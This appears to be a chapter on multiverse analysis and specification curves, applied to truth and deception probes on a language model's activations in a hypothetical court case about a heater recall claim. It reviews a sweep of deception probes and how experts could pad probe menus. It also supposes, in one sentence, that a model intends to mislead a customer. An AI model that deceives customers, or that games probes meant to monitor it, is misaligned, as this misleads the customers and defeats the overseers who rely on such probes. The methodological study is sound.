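With a fixed protocol, a court sees the verdict of one specification and can't tell whether another defensible one would reverse it. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification and reports all the results. This also makes a private search less useful to an expert. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) points out that the method needs no record of which analyses a researcher tried. If the shop's expert ran 100 probes on a rented computer and reported one, the other 99 would still appear in the multiverse, as long as the menu of options covered them.

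### How the method works

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in 2016 by re-examining a psychology study of how fertility and relationship status affect women's political attitudes. They identified five choices in preparing the data, such as which women to count as single and how to estimate cycle length. They took alternatives from the original researchers' other papers and ran the analysis for every combination, up to 210. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* that the claimed effect depended heavily on these choices, especially on the definition of "single".

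In 2020, Simonsohn and colleagues proposed the specification curve, which displays such results in one picture. The analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest and plots them as a rising line. Below the line is a grid with one row per option, and a mark under each result whose specification used that option. For the heater sentence, the line would show each specification's score on a common scale, with the threshold at 0. If nearly all the specifications using layer 12 scored above 0, the court could see from the marks in that row that early layers tended to give "represented as true".

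The method also produces a p-value for the whole curve, though Rohrer and colleagues report doubts about whether the hypothesis it tests is sensible. For probes, that hypothesis would presumably be that no specification detects truth, and rejecting it would do little to settle a dispute about one sentence.

A multiverse analysis can support a finding or undermine it. Rohrer had earlier used a specification curve to study whether birth order affects traits such as risk-taking, and for almost every trait the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference. By contrast, *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (Cassee and Feldt, 2025) reanalysed a study that Cassee had co-written on how automated testing affects the way programmers review code, and the published result rarely held. Only six of 3,072 specifications, which varied nine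 choices, reproduced it, and each of the nine choices could reverse it.

Some choices, such as the penalty on large weights, have no natural list of options because they can be any positive number. Bell and colleagues therefore run a sample of settings and fit a statistical model that predicts the results of the rest. They then run the settings that would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. They applied this to the dispute over training methods that Cooper and colleagues had examined, and found that the simpler method beat Adam over a wide range of learning rates but did worse outside that range. The learning rate accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation. Adam's second setting, which had nearly erased the difference in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, had almost no effect here. Both results can be correct, since a careful search may find a few good settings that barely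 affect the overall results.

For probes, this shortcut is riskier than running every analysis, because a model that assumes smooth changes between layers could miss a sudden reversal. Fitting one more probe also takes very little compute.

Gelman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, and his colleagues now describe multiverse analysis as mainly a tool for criticism, because it shows what a researcher might have reported instead. The shop's expert could use it this way against the customer's expert. She would take the options from the other expert's publications, so she wouldn't need to defend any of them herself. Using a multiverse to decide what the model represented is harder, because every option then has to be a sound way of answering that question.

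### The sweep of 2,000 deception probes

The sweep by Natarajan and colleagues appears to be the closest thing to a multiverse analysis of truth probes. They varied four choices to find which most affect a deception probe's accuracy, and used analysis of variance to calculate each choice's share of the variance in AUROC. A choice's share is the variance of the average AUROCs for its options, divided by the variance of all the results. For example, if probes at two layers average 0.70 and 0.72, and all the results have a standard deviation of 0.10, the layer's share is 0.01²/0.10², or 1 per cent.

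| Choice | Options for Gemma 2 9B | Share, Gemma 2 9B | Share, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | Up to 57 | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 3 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 12 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Natarajan and colleagues argue that the instruction pair matters most because it determines which kind of deceptive intent the probe learns to recognise, whereas the training facts determine only the subject matter.

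The options tested could also explain part of this result. Seven of the 57 pairs were controls about jokes, ignorance and other behaviour that isn't deceptive. If the sweep included them, it compared probes for deception with probes for something else, which would raise the pair's share. The token rules, however, were fairly similar. They used the first five tokens of an answer, the first ten, all but the last ten, all but the last five, or only the chat-template tokens. None used only the word that completes a claim, so the 0.6 per cent is little evidence about how much the choice between "recalled" and the full stop matters in the heater sentence.

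The sweep also covered at most a fifth of the full multiverse, since it included 2,000 probes and every combination of 57 pairs, 12 sets of facts, five token rules and three layers would require 10,260. According to the text, the researchers scored the probes on their small validation set, but a figure caption refers to the evaluation datasets, so it isn't entirely clear which data the shares describe.

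On one dataset, where a prompt pressures the model to lie about something it knows, changing only the instruction pair raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The standard pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, while the better one contrasts inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods. The researchers picked the better pair after seeing its result, but when they repeated the selection on random halves of the data, they chose the same pair nine times out of ten.

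However, just reversing the standard probe's sign would have raised its AUROC to 0.626, achieving more than three-quarters of the improvement. Much of the benefit of a better pair on this dataset therefore came from getting the sign right.

### Small shares and large reversals

The layer's small share doesn't conflict with the reversals that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers, because the sweep started at layer 20. The sweep also measured accuracy over whole datasets, so two layers with the same AUROC would add nothing to the layer's share, even if their probes disagreed about the heater sentence.

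Shares of variance also exaggerate the contrast between choices because they are based on squared differences. The instruction pair's share is 26 times the layer's, but AUROC typically differed only about five times as much between pairs as between layers (√26 ≈ 5.1).

A choice can also have a large effect in combination with others and almost none on average. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, developed a tool called DECIDE that measures both. Its usual version calculates two quantities for each choice:

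main effect = variance between the options, after averaging over all combinations of the other choices

total effect = variance between the options within each combination of the other choices, averaged over those combinations

Suppose a probe at layer 8 gives "represented as true" (coded 1) when the expert trains it on plain statements and "represented as false" (coded 0) when she includes negations. At layer 20, both give 0. The averages are then 0.5 for layer 8 and 0 for layer 20, and their variance, 0.0625, is the layer's main effect. The variance between layers is 0.25 with plain training and 0 with negations, and the mean of these, 0.125, is the layer's total effect. An analyst who compared only the averages would miss half of the layer's influence.

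Rewolinski and colleagues found a more extreme case in a multiverse analysis of whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier, which had seven choices and 1,728 specifications. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of the damage had a main effect of 0.001 but a total effect of 1.035, the third largest of the seven. An analyst looking only at average effects would have dropped this choice from the multiverse as harmless. The 23.6 per cent that Natarajan and colleagues' four choices leave unexplained could likewise include combinations in which the layer matters, though they report that interactions between the pair and the training facts were minor.

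DECIDE can also rank choices by their worst-case effect, using the largest range instead of the average variance. In an artificial example with 12 choices and 4,096 specifications, one choice lowered accuracy by 0.30 when six others all had particular settings, and otherwise had no effect. It ranked last on average and first in the worst case. A court judging a single statement needs to know about such rare combinations, because the specification in an expert's report may be one of them. But nearly every choice will reverse a two-way verdict somewhere in a large multiverse, so the worst-case ranking would be more informative for scores on a common scale than for verdicts.

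### 240 specifications for the heater sentence

Suppose the experts agree on four layers (12, 28, 44 and 60), three token rules ("recalled", the full stop, or the mean over the sentence), two probe types (logistic regression and difference of means), five training sets and two thresholds. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 240 specifications. The table shows invented results for each training set, where "false" means "represented as false".

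| Training set | Specifications | Verdict "false" | Pass the control test | Pass, with verdict "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain city statements | 48 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| City statements with negations | 48 | 30 | 14 | 11 |
| Company facts | 48 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Instruction pair | 48 | 22 | 4 | 2 |
| Recall claims about other products | 48 | 40 | 36 | 34 |
| All | 240 | 130 | 60 | 51 |

Of the 240 specifications, 130 (54 per cent) give "represented as false". This count gives a probe that fails on every sentence with "not" the same weight as one that works, so the near tie is weak evidence for a lawyer for the shop who wants to argue that probes are no better than tossing a coin.

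The court can remove the bad probes without looking at their verdicts on the heater sentence. Suppose it runs every specification on 200 sealed recall claims, presented under the shop's instructions, and keeps those that classify at least 180 claims correctly. Suppose also that 60 specifications pass, and 51 of them (85 per cent) give "represented as false", compared with 44 per cent of the 180 specifications that fail. The apparent tie came from combining two groups whose majorities gave opposite verdicts.

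The filtered result depends heavily on one training set, because 36 of the 60 surviving specifications use probes trained on recall claims. Of the other 24, 17 (71 per cent) give "represented as false". The shop's expert could object that the recall-trained probes passed because their training data resembled the test. That resemblance is also a good reason to trust them on a disputed recall claim, but they could all have learned the same irrelevant feature of how people write about recalls.

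Testing so many specifications also means that some weak ones pass by chance. If 180 probes with 85 per cent accuracy were tested, four or five would probably pass. A few such probes among 60 have little effect on the overall count, but an expert who could report only one specification might pick one of them.

### Padding the menu

An expert can cherry-pick the menu too. Suppose the customer's expert asks four people to write recall claims and lists each person's claims as a separate training set, although probes trained on the four sets behave identically. The menu grows to 384 specifications, of which 250 give "represented as false". The unfiltered share rises from 54 to 65 per cent without any new evidence about the heater.

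The shop's expert can do the same with four versions of the plain city statements. Only 172 of the 384 specifications (45 per cent) then give "represented as false", so the majority verdict is reversed. Both experts could truthfully testify that they had reported every specification in their set.

The control test keeps the shop's expert from changing the filtered share, which stays at 85 per cent because no probe trained on plain city statements passes. The customer's expert can still raise it to 153 of 168, or 91 per cent, by counting the recall claims four times. The court could prevent this by averaging the results of near-duplicates and then counting them as a single option.

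Near-duplicates aren't always obvious from their wording. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the scores of probes with different instruction pairs across all their test examples. The pairs for white lies, exaggeration, evasion, tricks, forgery and false alarms describe different behaviour, but their probes' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Listing all six separately would be close to counting one probe six times. The probe for counterfeit evidence didn't fit into any group. The experts could therefore group specifications by how their scores correlate on labelled statements, but they would have to agree on a cutoff before seeing the heater result.

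Even after grouping, the number of specifications exaggerates the amount of evidence. If n results all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 60 specifications with a correlation of 0.5, this is 60/30.5, or about two. A court that hears "51 of 60" may imagine 60 witnesses when it has the equivalent of two.

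### Why 85 per cent is not a probability

Rohrer and colleagues warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the result most specifications produce is the one most likely to be correct. An 85 per cent share of specifications doesn't mean an 85 per cent chance that the model represented the heater claim as false, because the specifications aren't a random sample and may share an error.

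On a stricter reading, which Rohrer and colleagues also describe, any result from a justified specification is possible. Nine of the 60 surviving specifications give "represented as true", so the court couldn't rule out either verdict. This seems too demanding for probes. If each of the 60 is 90 per cent accurate, on average six will be wrong about any given statement, even when the model represents it clearly, and nine is not far above six.

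Labelled statements allow a better answer than psychologists can usually give, because psychologists usually don't know the truth about the effect they are studying. The court could run the same 60 specifications on a second set of recall claims with known answers and pick out the claims for which 80 to 90 per cent of the specifications gave "represented as false". An 85 per cent share would be strong evidence if 19 of 20 such claims were false, but weak evidence if only 12 were. The second set would have to be new, because the specifications were kept for doing well on the first. The result would also depend on how many of the new claims were false overall, so the experts should report that number.

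### Disputed menus and different questions

Experts who agree to run a multiverse analysis may still disagree about which specifications to include. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether digital technology harms teenagers. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three large surveys and concluded that any link between technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues objected to some of their choices, ran another specification curve analysis on the same surveys, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

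DECIDE helps explain why these studies could differ. When Rewolinski and colleagues applied it to Orben and Przybylski's analyses, the choice of how to measure technology use had the largest total effect in all three surveys. Twenge and colleagues changed that choice by looking at social media specifically. However, DECIDE can only rank the options it is given, so a court can't use it to find out which options are missing.

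In the heater case, each side could submit options, and the court could run every resulting specification and publish each one's verdict and test results. Anyone who rejected an option could then remove it and recount the verdicts. The experts might still disagree, but the court could see whether their disagreement changed the outcome. If the filtered majority were the same with either side's options, the court wouldn't need to decide whose options were better.

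A multiverse can also mix analyses that answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite Auspurg's critique of a set of multiverse analyses in political science. After she chose a single quantity to estimate, many of the models no longer made sense, and those models had produced much of the variation. The original analyses had combined uncertainty about which quantity to estimate with uncertainty about its value.

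The heater menu has this problem because the instruction pair trains a probe to detect an intention to deceive, while the other four training sets concern truth. Both approaches are defensible, but they may disagree, since a model could intend to mislead a customer with a statement it represents as true. The objection is sound but makes little difference in this example. Removing the instruction pair changes the unfiltered share from 54 to 56 per cent and the filtered share from 85 to 88 per cent. It would matter more if half the specifications used an empty conversation and half used the original exchange. The experts should then run two multiverses and let the court decide which question it wants answered.

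Separating the questions allows more cherry-picking, because an expert could look at the results before deciding which analyses are equivalent. Rohrer and colleagues raise this concern and add that researchers might leave out a multiverse analysis that doesn't support their conclusion.

### Whether the pattern repeats

A multiverse analysis of one case may be of little help in predicting which choices will matter in the next. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, using 211 samples of participants from ten psychology projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same experiment. For each laboratory, they varied the rules for excluding people and calculating scores, usually producing thousands of results.

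The same choice had different effects in different laboratories, even though they all followed the same protocol. In a self-control experiment, the accuracy cutoff for including participants caused the most variation at one laboratory, while the definition of an outlier caused the most at another. Larger samples didn't reliably reduce the spread. Across the projects, the median correlation between sample size and spread was only 0.09.

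Chance probably explains much of this, because most of the laboratories had around 100 participants or fewer and most of the effects under study were close to zero. Researchers can test probes on thousands of statements, so they should be able to measure the effect of a choice more reliably. Natarajan and colleagues provide some support for this. They split each dataset in half and ranked instruction pairs on both halves. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.69, but this dropped to 0.20 on a dataset where all the probes did poorly. But both halves came from the same dataset, and a new product or language model could change the ranking more. An expert therefore shouldn't drop an option merely because it made no difference in an earlier case.

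The psychology data also suggest that analytic flexibility has limits. The 211 samples provided 294 sets of results, because some experiments measured several outcomes. In 205 of these sets (70 per cent), no specification produced a significant effect in the predicted direction, so a dishonest researcher who tried thousands of analyses would usually have found nothing to report. When the search did succeed, however, it could seriously distort the results. In one project on cooperation, taking the most significant result from each laboratory raised the average effect from −0.03 to 0.45 standard deviations.

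These figures may be too optimistic for probes. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues varied only how they prepared the data, so their specifications used largely the same participants and measurements. Changing a probe's layer or training set, however, can alter what it detects.

### Registering the menu

Researchers can preregister a multiverse analysis just as they would a single analysis. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues registered their list of choices and options before starting the analysis, and later documented minor corrections. Rewolinski and colleagues note that other researchers have since developed protocols for preregistering multiverse analyses.

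In the heater case, the experts would need to register both the range of settings and the measure they apply to each, since Bell and colleagues define a multiverse by both. If they registered only the range, one expert could later count verdicts while the other averaged scores, and they might reach opposite conclusions from the same 240 specifications. They would also need to register the control test, the rule for grouping near-duplicates, and the share of surviving specifications required for a verdict. With a required share of 80 per cent, the heater result of 85 per cent would count as "represented as false", but with 90 per cent the court would have no result.

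Olsson-Collentine and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister the one analysis they consider best and report a multiverse alongside it. They acknowledge the objection that preferring one analysis makes no sense if all the options are equally good, but reply that the options are rarely exactly equivalent and most researchers do have a preference. Reporting both would suit a court, which needs a verdict but also needs to know how easily a different analysis would change it. If the registered probe gave "represented as false", the court would learn that 85 per cent of the specifications that passed the control test agreed. If it gave "represented as true", the expert would have to explain why her probe deserved more trust than the 51 that contradicted it.

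When the model's weights are public, registration can't stop an expert from running the whole multiverse in private and then proposing a menu that suits her client. But a menu is harder to rig than a single probe. In the unfiltered heater example, the shop's expert would need only 21 more specifications with the verdict "represented as true" to create a majority, and even bad probes would count. Among the specifications that pass the control test, she would need 43 more, and each would have to classify at least 180 of the 200 sealed claims correctly. A rule against near-duplicates would prevent her from using 43 versions of the same probe.
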